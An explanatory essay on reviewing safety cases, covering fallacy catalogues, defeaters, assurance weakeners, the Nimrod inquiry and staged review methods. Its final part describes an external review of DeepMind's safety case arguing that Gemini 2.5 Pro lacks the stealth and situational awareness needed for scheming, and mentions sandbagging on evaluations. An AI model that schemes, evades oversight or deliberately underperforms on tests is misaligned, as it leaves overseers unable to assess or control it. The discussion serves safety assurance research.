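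A larger sample does not help if it fails to represent the conditions the claim covers. Texas State University's *Unwarranted Generalization* gives the example of someone who decides against a new Honda because an uncle had a small, noisy one in the 1970s. The same mistake can be less obvious in a safety argument. Yuan and Kelly point out that engineers often base their expectations of how people will use a system on experience with other systems. If engineers tested the insulin pump only at adult doses, another 4,000 such tests would provide no evidence about doses for children. The reviewer should ask how the test conditions differ from the conditions of use, and the author should test under the missing conditions or exclude them from the claim.

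A small sample is not always a fault. *Fallacies and Argument Appraisal* (2007) explains that the number of instances needed depends on the context and on the kind of thing one is reasoning about. A chemist can learn the melting point of a pure metal from one sample, but a manufacturer can learn very little about nurses in general from one nurse.

In the catalogue, "destroying the exception" means ignoring an exception to a general rule. Palomar College's *Dicto Simpliciter* illustrates it with someone who wants to ticket an ambulance because nobody may run a red light. The Fallacy Files' *The Fallacy of Accident* gives the form: Xs are normally Ys; A is an X, though an abnormal one; therefore A is a Y.

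The same reasoning can be built into a design. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did not work for about nine seconds. Yuan and Kelly recount that a safety feature prevented braking until both wheels were on the ground, because braking in the air is dangerous. An aircraft that has landed normally has both wheels down, but this one had tilted in the crosswind and landed on one. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire.

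The reviewer should ask when a rule of this kind would fail and what the system would do then. The author can state the exceptions and argue for each one separately, or change the design to handle them. "Destroying the rule" seems to be the converse fallacy, generalising from an exception. An invented example is an instruction that nurses may ignore a pump's alarm because one nurse once did so without harm.

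The anecdotal group also includes arguments that choose between options. Suppose an author shows that two designs for a valve are dangerous and concludes that the third is safe. The third may be the best of the three and still not be safe enough, and there may be a fourth design. The reviewer should ask what directly supports the favoured option.

### Leaving out evidence and context

An argument whose premises are all true and well supported can still fail because it leaves something out. Such omissions are difficult to find because checking what is written won't reveal them. A reviewer has to know what a complete argument of that kind would contain.

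The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole is safe merely because its parts are. Yuan and Kelly set out an argument that an aircraft engine's controller is safe because its fuel management, thrust reverser and communications functions each operate safely and there are no hazardous interactions between them. Without the premise about interactions, the argument would commit this fallacy.

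A single sentence about interactions may summarize a lot of work. Three functions have three pairs, but 20 have 190 (n functions have n(n − 1)/2), not counting interactions among three or more. The reviewer should ask how the author looked for interactions and which ones the search could have missed. To repair the argument, the author needs to analyse the interactions and test the parts working together. The opposite fault, fallacious division, is inferring something about a part from the whole. In a hypothetical hospital, a low overall rate of pump errors does not show that the children's ward has a low rate.

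Ignoring available counter-evidence means making a claim without addressing existing evidence that refutes it. The Nimrod safety case classed a fuel leak as "Improbable" because past data put its probability between one in a million and one in ten million. Yuan and Kelly list the later inquiry's criticisms of this reasoning. The incident database might not have recorded every minor leak, and the maintenance staff could have told the safety case's writers that leaks from the fuel couplings were, in their view, far more frequent than the data suggested.

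The reviewer therefore asks who would know if the claim were wrong, and whether anyone has consulted them. If contrary evidence turns up, the author can explain why it doesn't apply or change the claim, but mustn't leave it out. Missing evidence leaves the same gap in the argument whether the author hid it or never found it.

The catalogue uses "oversimplification" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean citing results from a model of the system without showing that the model matches the system. The model may be a computer simulation, a fault tree or a mathematical specification. Yuan and Kelly illustrate this with the Warsaw accident and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Even a flawless proof that the braking software met its specification would not have helped, because the specification was wrong about landings.

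This matters most when the model produces a very small number. Suppose that a model puts the probability of an accident at one in a million flights, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then

(0.99 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.01 × 1/1,000) ≈ 11/1,000,000.

This is 11 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Lowering the model's estimate to one in a billion would barely change the total. So the reviewer should ask what evidence shows that the model behaves like the real system, and under which conditions anyone has compared them. The author can repair the argument by comparing the model's predictions with measurements, including some taken under unusual conditions.

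Missing context can be as damaging as missing evidence. Suppose a pump has excellent test results, all obtained at room temperature on a level table. These support a claim about hospital wards but not one about ambulances. If the author hasn't said where people will use the pump, the reviewer can't tell whether the evidence is enough, so the first repair is to add that information.

### Why the groups follow the type of argument

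Greenwell and colleagues first sorted the fallacies as Damer does, by whether a premise is irrelevant, an inference is unacceptable or the evidence is insufficient. They abandoned this grouping in 2006 because it didn't suit reviewers, though Yuan and colleagues were still using it in 2016. A reviewer had to notice that something was irrelevant before looking it up under "irrelevant". The groups also didn't match the kinds of argument found in safety cases, and some fallacies were hard to place. For example, Damer calls fallacious composition an unacceptable inference, but further evidence about interactions can repair it, so it looks like a case of insufficient evidence.

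Wasson argues in *On Classification in the Study of Failure, and a Challenge to Classifiers* that the value of a classification's properties depends on what people want to do with it. Unlike someone compiling statistics on past mistakes, a reviewer with an unread safety case doesn't yet know which mistakes, if any, it contains, and so needs groups that are recognisable before a mistake is found. For example, a reviewer can see that an argument uses statistics and then check it against the five mathematical entries without already suspecting any of them.

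Greenwell and colleagues suggest an order for checking an argument against the catalogue. The reviewer first checks the structure for circular reasoning, then whether the premises are relevant and whether any authorities and standards fit the context. The reviewer then checks the statistics and looks for claims with no evidence or only anecdotes. If the argument follows an accepted pattern, the reviewer checks that every part of it has been filled in. Finally, the reviewer checks the wording, since different parts of an argument may use the same term differently.

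The grouping only partly achieves its aim. "Mathematical fallacies" and "fallacious appeals" correspond to recognisable types of argument, but "omission of key evidence" is a defect, not a type of argument. To use that group, the reviewer has to suspect that something is missing, which is the difficulty the team wanted to remove. Patterns of good arguments help more. Yuan and Kelly offer ten, each with questions to ask, and argue that these patterns are useful while the author is still writing, whereas a list of fallacies helps only afterwards. They also note that many apparent examples of traditional fallacies are good arguments.

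### When one step fits several labels

The author in the earlier example cites tests of a pump's old software to support a claim about the new version. This is an unjustified comparison, because the author hasn't shown that the versions are alike. The old pumps are also an unrepresentative sample of the new ones, and the argument omits key evidence about the changes. These three labels come from different groups, although Greenwell and colleagues expected little overlap between groups.

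They worried about overlap because different labels might call for incompatible repairs. Under Damer's scheme, a reviewer could call a premise irrelevant, in which case the author should delete it, or insufficient, in which case the author should add to it. But the two repairs can be compatible. In the argument about training flight crews, the author could delete the premises about specifications and add evidence that the training works. All three labels for the pump argument lead to the same repair, which is to find out what changed and whether it matters.

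Identifying the faulty step and explaining the fault matters more than choosing the best name for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a fallacy, and quotes a critic, Schwartz, who complains that textbooks supply labels without usable criteria for applying them. The same complaint applies to the 2006 paper, which fully defines only one fallacy, arguing from ignorance, and refers readers to a separate document for the others. A reviewer who writes only "improper authority" in the margin tells the author very little about what to fix. A more useful comment, with or without the label, would be "This committee assessed the pump's wiring, but the claim is about its software."

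Reviewers who find a fault that fits no label should report it anyway. The team designed the catalogue so that others could add entries, including industry-specific versions of existing ones.

### A worked paragraph

The following paragraph is invented. Its author wants to use the safety record of an older pump, the Mark 1, to argue that a modified version, the Mark 2, is safe.

> (1) The Mark 1 pump has been in use for six years, and hospitals have reported no overdoses. (2) The Mark 2 is essentially the same pump, with a touchscreen in place of buttons and a wireless link that lets pharmacists change the dose remotely. (3) The touchscreen and the wireless link have each passed their safety tests. (4) Nurses in one intensive care unit used the Mark 2 to give 600 doses without a mistake. (5) A separate flow sensor records every dose the Mark 1 gives, and we have read the complete records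 of all 2,000 pumps and found that the dose limiter never let through a dose above its limit. (6) The Mark 2 is therefore safe for use on general wards.

A reviewer might report the following.

| Sentence | Finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arguing from ignorance: nothing shows that hospitals would have noticed and reported overdoses | Compare recorded doses with prescriptions, or describe the reporting system and how well it works |
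| 2 | Unjustified comparison: "essentially the same" passes over two changes to how staff set the dose | List every change, analyse the hazards it brings, and reuse old evidence only where the change makes no difference |
| 3 | Fallacious composition: separate tests do not show that the parts work safely together | Analyse and test what happens when a nurse and a pharmacist change the dose at the same time |
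| 4 | Insufficient and unrepresentative sample: few doses, all in one unit, to support a claim about general wards | Run a larger trial on general wards, or limit the claim to intensive care |

Sentence 2 is the most important of these, because the whole argument depends on the two pumps being alike. Yuan and Kelly propose questions for arguments from past data, including whether any modification has made the old experience invalid. They mention that the Nimrod had been modified to allow refuelling in flight. The new pump's wireless link makes it possible for a pharmacist in another room to select the wrong patient, which was impossible on the Mark 1. Six more years of perfect service from the Mark 1 would not make this mistake less likely.

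The reviewer could also call "essentially the same" vague. But reporting this as a separate finding would be unhelpful, because a list of the changes would fix both faults.

Sentence 4 looks like the most relevant evidence because it is about the right pump. But by the same calculation as for the insulin pump, 600 doses without a mistake are consistent with an error rate of up to about one in 200. Nurses on general wards also usually look after more patients than nurses in intensive care, which could make mistakes more likely.

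The reasoning in sentence 5 is sound, but a reviewer could easily flag it as a fallacy. The author argues that the limiter never failed because nobody found a failure, which resembles the argument in sentence 1. But here the author describes the search. A sensor separate from the limiter records every dose, and somebody read the records of every pump. If the limiter had let through an excessive dose, the records should show it. A careful reviewer might still ask how the author knows that the sensors were accurate.

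It also doesn't fix the problem with sentence 1. The limiter stops doses above a fixed maximum, but a dose below that maximum can still be an overdose for a small child. It doesn't yet show anything about the Mark 2 either, because the author never says that the new pump has the same limiter, or that a dose sent over the wireless link has to pass through it.

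## Later catalogues based on gaps in evidence and reasons for doubt

The reviewer of the Mark 2 pump looked for bad steps in the author's sentences. A reviewer can also start from a claim and ask what would make it false. For the claim that a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its flight, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the objection "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." This objection is a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

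The battery claim may be wrong because the monitor is badly calibrated, even if the reasoning behind it is faultless. If the monitor shows 90% and the flight needs 60%, it is reasonable to conclude that the battery has enough charge. None of the 33 fallacies describes a badly calibrated instrument. Gohar and colleagues wanted a list that covered the claims and evidence in a safety case as well as its reasoning.

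They also wanted to make the search for doubts less haphazard. Some organisations look for defeaters once and others repeatedly, and the results depend on the analysts' judgement and imagination. John Rushby and colleagues, whom they quote, suggested that a systematic search for defeaters might counteract confirmation bias.

Eliminative argumentation is built on such a search. Authors list the defeaters of a claim and gain confidence in it by removing them one by one. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024) gives an example with three defeaters under the claim that a light turns on. If one of them were a burnt-out bulb, testing the bulb would remove it. The method is only as good as the list, and nobody can be sure that a list of defeaters, like a list of hazards, is complete. A catalogue might prompt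 people to add defeaters they would otherwise miss.

### How Gohar and colleagues collected their defeaters

The team searched three research databases for papers published from 2004 to 2024, using terms such as "safety cases", "defeaters", "fallacies" and "doubts", and followed citations to and from the key papers. It left out the many papers that contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters. After adding safety arguments that its members had written for drones, the team had six safety arguments from ten papers.

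Two authors then coded the defeaters independently, attaching a short label to each new kind. The team merged overlapping labels and revised the rest until it reached a consensus. The team does not report how often the two coders agreed beforehand, so it is hard to know whether another pair would have produced the same categories.

The choice of papers also limits the taxonomy. It includes only defeaters that had already been published or that the team thought of itself, so it leaves out doubts that companies kept private. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that relying on existing literature may reinforce known patterns, and attribute the small sample to the shortage of public safety cases. The "real-world defeaters" in their title are therefore objections to published arguments, not a record of why systems failed in service.

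### The seven categories

| Category | What is in doubt | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning | The battery has never had a fault, so it is healthy |
| Contextual | The conditions of use | Unless the pilot miscalculates the length of the mission |
| Evidence validity | The data or tests | Unless the tests for maximum wind speed left out turbulence |
| Requirements | What engineers asked the system to do | Unless the diagnostics do not check the communications system |
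| Structural | The design | Unless a short circuit damages the transmitter and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | Other people's intentions | Unless somebody jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | The limits of knowledge, or chance | Unless random turbulence stops the drone avoiding an obstacle |

The first category contains 18 fallacies, which Gohar and colleagues credit to Greenwell and colleagues. But Gohar's team sorts them by relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, a grouping that Greenwell's team abandoned. The 18 also include hasty generalisation and drawing the wrong conclusion, which are not among Greenwell's 33 fallacies.

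They also mislabel one of their examples, using "gambler's fallacy" for the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. A gambler commits this fallacy by thinking that a run of heads makes tails more likely on the next toss, although the tosses are independent. Someone who argues from the drone's record is estimating a failure rate from experience, which is reasonable. By the same calculation as for the insulin pump, 100 successful flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to about one flight in 33. The argument is weak because the sample is small, and an author who looked up the gambler's fallacy would not learn that more flights would help.

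The other six categories are mostly ways the world could make a claim false, so they overlap with hazard analysis. Gohar and colleagues distinguish defeaters from the results of a fault tree or a failure analysis because defeaters target weaknesses in the argument. This distinction is clear for the uncalibrated monitor, which gives a reason to distrust a reading, but less clear for another of their examples, a battery that comes loose in flight, which any competent failure analysis should already include. The overlap is useful in practice because a reviewer can check that the safety argument deals with each listed failure.

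The categories also overlap with one another, as the team admits. Interference that blocks the battery readings is contextual, but it becomes adversarial if someone causes it deliberately. The two call for different responses, because an engineer can measure how often accidental interference occurs, whereas an attacker may choose the worst moment.

A few of the defeaters are too general to act on. One is that an unforeseen phenomenon might cause the drone to misidentify an obstacle. This kind of objection applies to every claim about every system, and no test could remove it. An author can only leave a margin for surprises and set up a way to learn of them, as Hawkins does with the procedure for reporting new hazards from the pump.

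For more specific doubts, Gohar and colleagues suggest remedies by category. They recommend backup equipment, maintenance and training for contextual defeaters, and data checks and test audits for doubts about evidence. If a requirement is missing or out of date, they suggest revising the requirements and tracing what else the change affects.

The team tried the taxonomy on an assurance case it was writing for a system that decides whether a drone may fly, given the mission, the weather and the operator's qualifications. This shows that the taxonomy's designers can use it. The team does not report how many defeaters the taxonomy helped it find, or how many, if any, fitted no category.

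### Assurance weakeners and what to do about them

An assurance weakener is a gap in evidence or a fault in reasoning that lowers justified confidence in an assurance case. Khakzad Shahandashti adopted the term because researchers were calling similar problems "deficits", "uncertainty", "fallacies" and "doubts", so a search for one word could miss work that used another. The taxonomy comes from a systematic review of this research. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues also published a mapping study of the same literature in 2024. They classified ways of thinking about doubt, whereas Gohar and colleagues classified specific doubts about particular systems.

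Khakzad Shahandashti divides weakeners into four kinds of uncertainty:

- **Aleatory uncertainty** comes from randomness in the system or its surroundings, such as gusts of wind.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from a gap in knowledge that more data could fill.
- **Ontological uncertainty** concerns problems that nobody has yet thought of.
- **Argumentation uncertainty** concerns the reasoning in the case, and includes fallacies.

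An invented example shows why it matters whether a doubt is aleatory or epistemic. Suppose the running time of a type of drone battery is normally distributed, with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If the operator limits flights to 24 minutes, about 2.3% of batteries will run out before that limit. More testing won't change that figure, so to lower it the operator has to shorten the flights or buy better batteries.

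If the engineers had estimated the 30-minute average from only four batteries, the standard error would be 3/√4 = 1.5 minutes. If the true average were 1.5 minutes lower than estimated, about 6.7% of batteries would run out too soon, nearly three times as many. More testing does help here, because a sample of 36 batteries would reduce the standard error to half a minute. A reviewer who wrote only "battery life is uncertain" would not tell the author whether to run more tests or allow a larger margin.

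The proposed remedies fall into three groups. Representation means recording a weakener in the case, for example by drawing a defeater under the claim it attacks. Identification means finding weakeners, and mitigation means reducing or removing them. The groups only index published methods, so a safety engineer who finds a fault in a case would still have to choose a method and work out the repair. Khakzad Shahandashti found that most ways of identifying defeaters still needed a lot of manual work by experts, and then tried generating defeaters with a language model.

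The new vocabulary is not entirely settled. The thesis defines weakeners as deficits and fallacies in its glossary, but as deficits and defeaters in its introduction. The glossary also defines a defeater as something that challenges the credibility of claims, evidence or inference rules, which seems broad enough to include many deficits. A team adopting these terms should agree on its own definitions first.

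The glossary's division of defeaters by target is easier to apply. Like Hawkins, it distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut an inference, but it also includes undermining defeaters, which cast doubt on the evidence. If an entry marked "closed" in the pump's hazard log turned out to be still open, that would undermine the log as evidence.

### What an accident inquiry found in the Nimrod safety case

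Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The British government published Haddon-Cave's inquiry as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct.

The safety case listed the fire hazard from this duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems, the defence company that carried out the first two phases of the work, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were in this state. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod then rated H73 "Tolerable", which it plainly was not. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE Systems'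 work without reading any of its reports.

Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is an unjustified comparison, because the aircraft had changed in that time. British Aerospace had added a second system to the duct in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. A duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 was also evidence against the assumption. But such an assumption can cause harm without appearing in the text, by making people careless about work they think is unnecessary. One adviser did not open the reports, so knowing the names of fallacies would not have helped there.

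The inquiry also listed 12 shortcomings that Haddon-Cave considered common in safety cases generally. ONR reproduces them in its guide for inspectors. The table groups them by where the fault lies.

| Where the fault lies | Shortcomings |
|---|---|
| The document | Excessive length; obscure language; as much attention to minor hazards as to catastrophic ones; no account of the system's age; arguing that the system is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe |
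| How people produce it | Routine outsourcing to consultants; too little input from operators and maintainers; cost out of proportion to the risk; digging through old design documents in place of fresh analysis; writing the case only to comply with rules |
| How people check and use it | Audits of the process instead of the substance; leaving the finished case on a shelf |

A reviewer can see only a few of these by looking at a single step of an argument. In the Nimrod case, a reviewer could check every inference without learning that the full version of the safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, or that operators at the aircraft's base did not know the original existed. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, said that the military system had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. His inquiry had recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", presumably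 so that authors would aim to describe the dangers.

ONR also reprints seven "traps" from an article by Tim Kelly, the co-author of Yuan and Kelly. In one, a diagram claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, when the real position is less simple. That claim is the second premise of the small hazard argument. A reader who checked the Nimrod's hazard log would have found that many of the hazards were still open. Another trap is the "illusion of pictures", in which a large, colourful diagram makes people overconfident in the argument.

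The regulator adds problems from its own reviews of nuclear safety cases. In one, an author assumes early in the document that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and later sections treat this as fact. In another, an author includes a safety margin for one uncertainty and then uses it up on another. A reviewer who reads one section at a time can miss either problem.

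ONR also warns that expert judgement usually favours the claim it is used to support. A long run of favourable judgements is suspicious, even though no single one is a fallacy. If each of ten independent judgements had an 80% chance of being favourable, all ten would be favourable only about 11% of the time. A reviewer has to look at the judgements together to notice such a run.

An accident inquiry, unlike a pair of reviewers reading a document, can compare the safety case with what happened, so nobody can dismiss the doubt about H73 as a matter of taste. But the investigators also knew the outcome, and they were examining a case that had failed. If nine out of ten safety cases are too long, the length of the Nimrod's does little to explain why the aircraft was lost. To learn which shortcomings predict accidents, researchers would also have to count them in the safety cases of systems that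 had no accident.

Similar faults occur elsewhere. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod safety case with a butcher's hygiene plan that predated an outbreak of illness. The butcher claimed that meat cooled faster than is physically possible, and left out the handling of bought-in products, where the errors that caused the outbreak occurred. The inspectors missed both faults.

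### The same claim reviewed in three ways

Gohar and colleagues give the example of an author who concludes from a drone's battery use on two one-minute flights that it has enough power for an eight-minute flight. The table shows how a reviewer might report the problem.

| Type of finding | What the reviewer writes | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacy | Insufficient and unrepresentative sample | Ask for more flights, including eight-minute ones, or limit the claim to one-minute flights |
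| Weakener | Epistemic uncertainty: nobody knows how fast the battery drains after the first minute | Measure it, then add a margin for any variation that remains |
| Defeater | Unless the drone has to return against a strong wind | Test or calculate that flight, then forbid it if the battery can't manage it |

A reviewer who knows nothing about drones can report the fallacy, because the text shows the mismatch between one minute and eight. A reviewer needs some knowledge of flying to think of the wind. The weakener helps least with finding the fault but most with planning the repair, because it separates what the team can learn from what it must allow for.

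The findings also lead to different tests. An author could respond to the fallacy with 50 eight-minute flights in calm weather, which would enlarge the sample but provide no evidence about wind. One flight in a strong wind would address the defeater, but the evidence about wind would come from a single flight.

Removing defeaters one at a time has a weakness of its own, which some invented numbers can show. Suppose the drone uses 5% of a full battery per minute in calm air, or 40% for the whole flight. If it spends four minutes flying against a wind that triples the rate, it uses

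(4 × 5%) + (4 × 15%) = 80%.

Suppose a drone needs 40% of its battery to get home in calm air and 80% in wind. With a full battery, it gets home even in wind. If an uncalibrated monitor shows a full battery when the charge is only 75%, the drone still gets home in calm air, but not in wind. An author who considers the two defeaters, wind and the faulty monitor, separately can correctly conclude that the claim that the drone will get home survives each one. Inferring from this that the claim survives both together would be the fallacy of composition.

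### Choosing a catalogue, and whether any of them helps

The list of fallacies is best suited to reviewing a finished argument, especially when the reviewer is not a specialist in the system. Defeaters are more useful to people who know the system well, and are most useful early, while a designer can still add a backup transmitter. The taxonomy of weakeners suits a team that has already collected its doubts and has to decide which ones need data, which need a margin and which need a rewritten argument. The Nimrod list is for managers and regulators, who can use it to check whether maintenance staff contributed to the case and whether anybody read it, before they examine its logic.

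None of these catalogues comes with evidence that reviewers find more faults by using it. Greenwell and colleagues had not yet compiled theirs when they read the three published safety cases. Gohar and colleagues left user studies to future work, and Khakzad Shahandashti's experiments tested a language model instead of human reviewers. ONR recommends the Nimrod list to its inspectors, and the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) covers the same faults in its manual on safety cases, *MASSC*. This suggests that experienced regulators recognise the faults, but it does not show how many more an inspector finds by using the list.

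A catalogue could make a review worse. Gohar and colleagues warn that people who stick to predefined categories may become less creative about new kinds of defeater. A fair experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case with planted flaws, but give only one group the catalogue. Some of the flaws would fit none of the catalogue's categories. If the group with the catalogue found more of the flaws that fit its categories but fewer of the others, the group's overall detection rate would depend on the mix of flaws the experimenter chose.

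## Carrying out a review of a safety argument

A reviewer with a catalogue of faults still has to decide where to start in a document of several hundred pages and what to do about each fault they find. Tim Kelly published a staged review method in 2007, which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) reproduces.

In Kelly's method, the reviewer identifies the argument, checks its structure, checks that it is explained well enough to judge, and then criticises the reasoning. SCSC adds a fifth step, an audit of the evidence. The later steps take more effort and more knowledge of the system. Each step also depends on the ones before it, so a reviewer who finds serious problems should consider stopping and sending the case back. A reviewer who continues may mistake a badly explained argument for a weak one.

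*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions another method, by Yamamoto and Morisaki, in which reviewers establish the context, identify problems, analyse the causes and revise the case. But the GSN standard still uses Kelly's stages.

A fault in the overall strategy is expensive to fix if it is found just before approval. SCSC recommends reviews throughout the project, with the regulator present if possible. If the regulator can't attend, a colleague can take the regulator's role. Regulators often won't approve an unfinished case, so the best response to hope for is usually "non-negative", meaning that nobody has seen a serious flaw so far.

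### DeepMind's safety case and its reviewers

A published review of a safety case for an AI system shows what these steps involve in practice. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. A model with such goals is "misaligned". DeepMind did not try to show that the model's goals were good. It argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to do serious damage:

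1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks either top human-level stealth or sufficient situational awareness.
3. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

Stealth here means acting without the people in charge noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about oneself and one's surroundings and being able to use them. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second premise with test results.

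*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed the safety case. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of work for one person. Between them they knew about safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI systems, but some had never worked on a safety case.

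The reviewers had little access and worked from DeepMind's published paper, its safety framework and the model card, a short public document about the model. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before the project started, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did not see a hazard log or a detailed description of how staff would use the model, if DeepMind had either.

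The team followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining assurance cases that uses CAE diagrams. Its main steps resemble Kelly's. Before any structured work, each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that members wouldn't influence each other's first impressions. When the team pooled these notes, they already contained many of the eventual findings, and members with more relevant experience had spotted more.

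At the end, the team went back to its first notes and found several significant points that the structured work had not developed, so keeping such notes is worthwhile. For example, the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability might be partial. The points in the notes also make it hard to tell how much the structured method added, since no second team reviewed the same case without it.

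### Recovering the argument from the document

The reviewer first finds the claims, assumptions, context and evidence, then the links between them. If the case is in prose, SCSC suggests highlighting each kind of element in a different colour, adding cross-references where the links aren't obvious, and redrawing the argument in GSN; a reviewer who can't redraw the argument probably hasn't understood it.

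Reviewing a safety argument can take a long time. Yu and colleagues mention a safety case for an air traffic control system that may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. SCSC calls searching through the documents "industrial archaeology" and warns that it can lead to repeated rounds of comments about presentation.

After a week of hunting for the argument, a reviewer has a long list of undefined abbreviations, broken references and badly labelled diagrams. These are real faults, but anyone can report them without understanding the argument. They are also easy to fix, so both sides can count closed comments and feel that the review is progressing. To criticise an inference, the reviewer needs to see the claim, its support and the link between them together, which are hard to find in a badly written document. If time runs out after two such rounds, nobody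 may have examined the reasoning.

A reviewer can reasonably reconstruct an argument that is missing a few links. If most are missing, it is more useful to return the document with one comment, such as "I can't find what supports the claim that the alarm is loud enough", than with 80 comments on layout.

A common mistake when reconstructing an argument is to repair it without noticing. A knowledgeable reviewer may think of a good reason why one statement supports another and draw an arrow between them, but the author may have had a worse reason, or none. The reviewer should mark any link the author didn't state and ask the author to confirm it.

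DeepMind had drawn its argument as a diagram, which made most of this easy, but the diagram and the text differed. In the diagram, the model "could not" cause severe harm, while in the abstract it was "almost certainly incapable" of it. The text also repeatedly limited the argument to harm through scheming, but the main claim in the diagram had no such limit. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The broader scope matters for the rest of the review because a claim about all severe harm needs far more support than a claim about harm through scheming.

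### Checking the structure

At this step the reviewer looks for circular reasoning, unsupported claims, evidence that supports no particular claim, and fragments disconnected from the rest of the argument. What counts as a fault depends on the stage of the project. An early draft may reasonably contain unsupported claims, but a final case should not.

Authors sometimes put a claim in a box where nobody will look for support. SCSC gives the example of "System X has no common-mode failures" (failures that disable several parts in the same way) in a context box, which is meant only for explaining terms. The statement is a large assumption. Authors can also put claims in strategy boxes. The reviewer can test for this by deleting the strategies and checking that the remaining claims still form a complete argument.

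DeepMind's case had different gaps. It attached evidence directly to claims without explaining why the evidence supported them, and it lacked what CAE users call side-warrants, statements that justify a step in the argument. For example, DeepMind claimed that its tests reflected the stealth a model would need in real scheming, and cited the tests themselves as evidence. A warrant would have explained why a model that fails those tests would also fail outside them.

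The usual mistake at this step is to treat a breach of the notation's rules as a fault in the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues listed DeepMind's use of "or" in the second premise as a breach, because CAE guidance discourages arguments in which either of two claims is enough. Yet the "or" follows from the first premise. If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is

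H requires (S and A); the model lacks S or lacks A; therefore no H.

This form is valid. If a burglar needs both a key and the alarm code, showing that he lacks one of them is enough to rule him out.

The stronger objection, which the reviewers also made, is that the first premise may be false. A model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm, for example if its users supplied the information it lacked. DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacked both abilities. If each claim of a missing ability has a 90% chance of being right, and errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one claim is right but only an 81% chance that both are.

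The errors probably aren't independent, either, because a model might deliberately do worse than it could (sandbagging) on both the stealth tests and the awareness tests.

### Checking that each term and claim is clear

A well-formed argument can still be too vague to judge. SCSC lists words that mean almost nothing until the author defines them, including "appropriate", "effective", "normal" and "timely". Grammar can also make a claim ambiguous. SCSC counts at least five correct readings of the claim "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe".

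Sometimes an argument's wording is clear but its author has left out a step. In another of SCSC's examples, the author argues that an industrial press is safe to operate because a cage surrounds its motor and drive belts. The missing step is the claim that the cage deals with the hazard of operators catching their hands in the machinery. Once that claim is stated, the reviewer can ask about the press's other hazards.

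DeepMind did not precisely define "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness" in its safety case. It also said the case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Under Kelly's method, gaps like these can be a reason to stop the review. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information. Since they could not easily do that, they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

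Reviewers can supply a definition so that a review can continue, but they can easily forget that they did. Barrett and colleagues searched for counterexamples to DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and singled out two as especially clear. One was a faulty update that the security firm CrowdStrike released in 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The other was a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

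Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold. The CrowdStrike outage caused a large enough loss, but it was an accident, so it refutes DeepMind's claim only if the claim covers accidental harm, which DeepMind has not specified. The review also briefly mentions the French bank Société Générale, which is a closer match because a trader there hid his positions on purpose. CrowdStrike still shows how much damage one bad change can do when ordinary controls fail.

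### Testing each step and auditing the evidence

The reviewer now asks whether the premises, if true, are strong enough to support the conclusion. SCSC lists six things to check, which the table applies to findings from the DeepMind review.

| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support cover the whole claim? | DeepMind described three components of situational awareness, and its tests did not directly cover them all |
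| Dependency | Are separate pieces of evidence really separate? | Nine of the 11 awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file |
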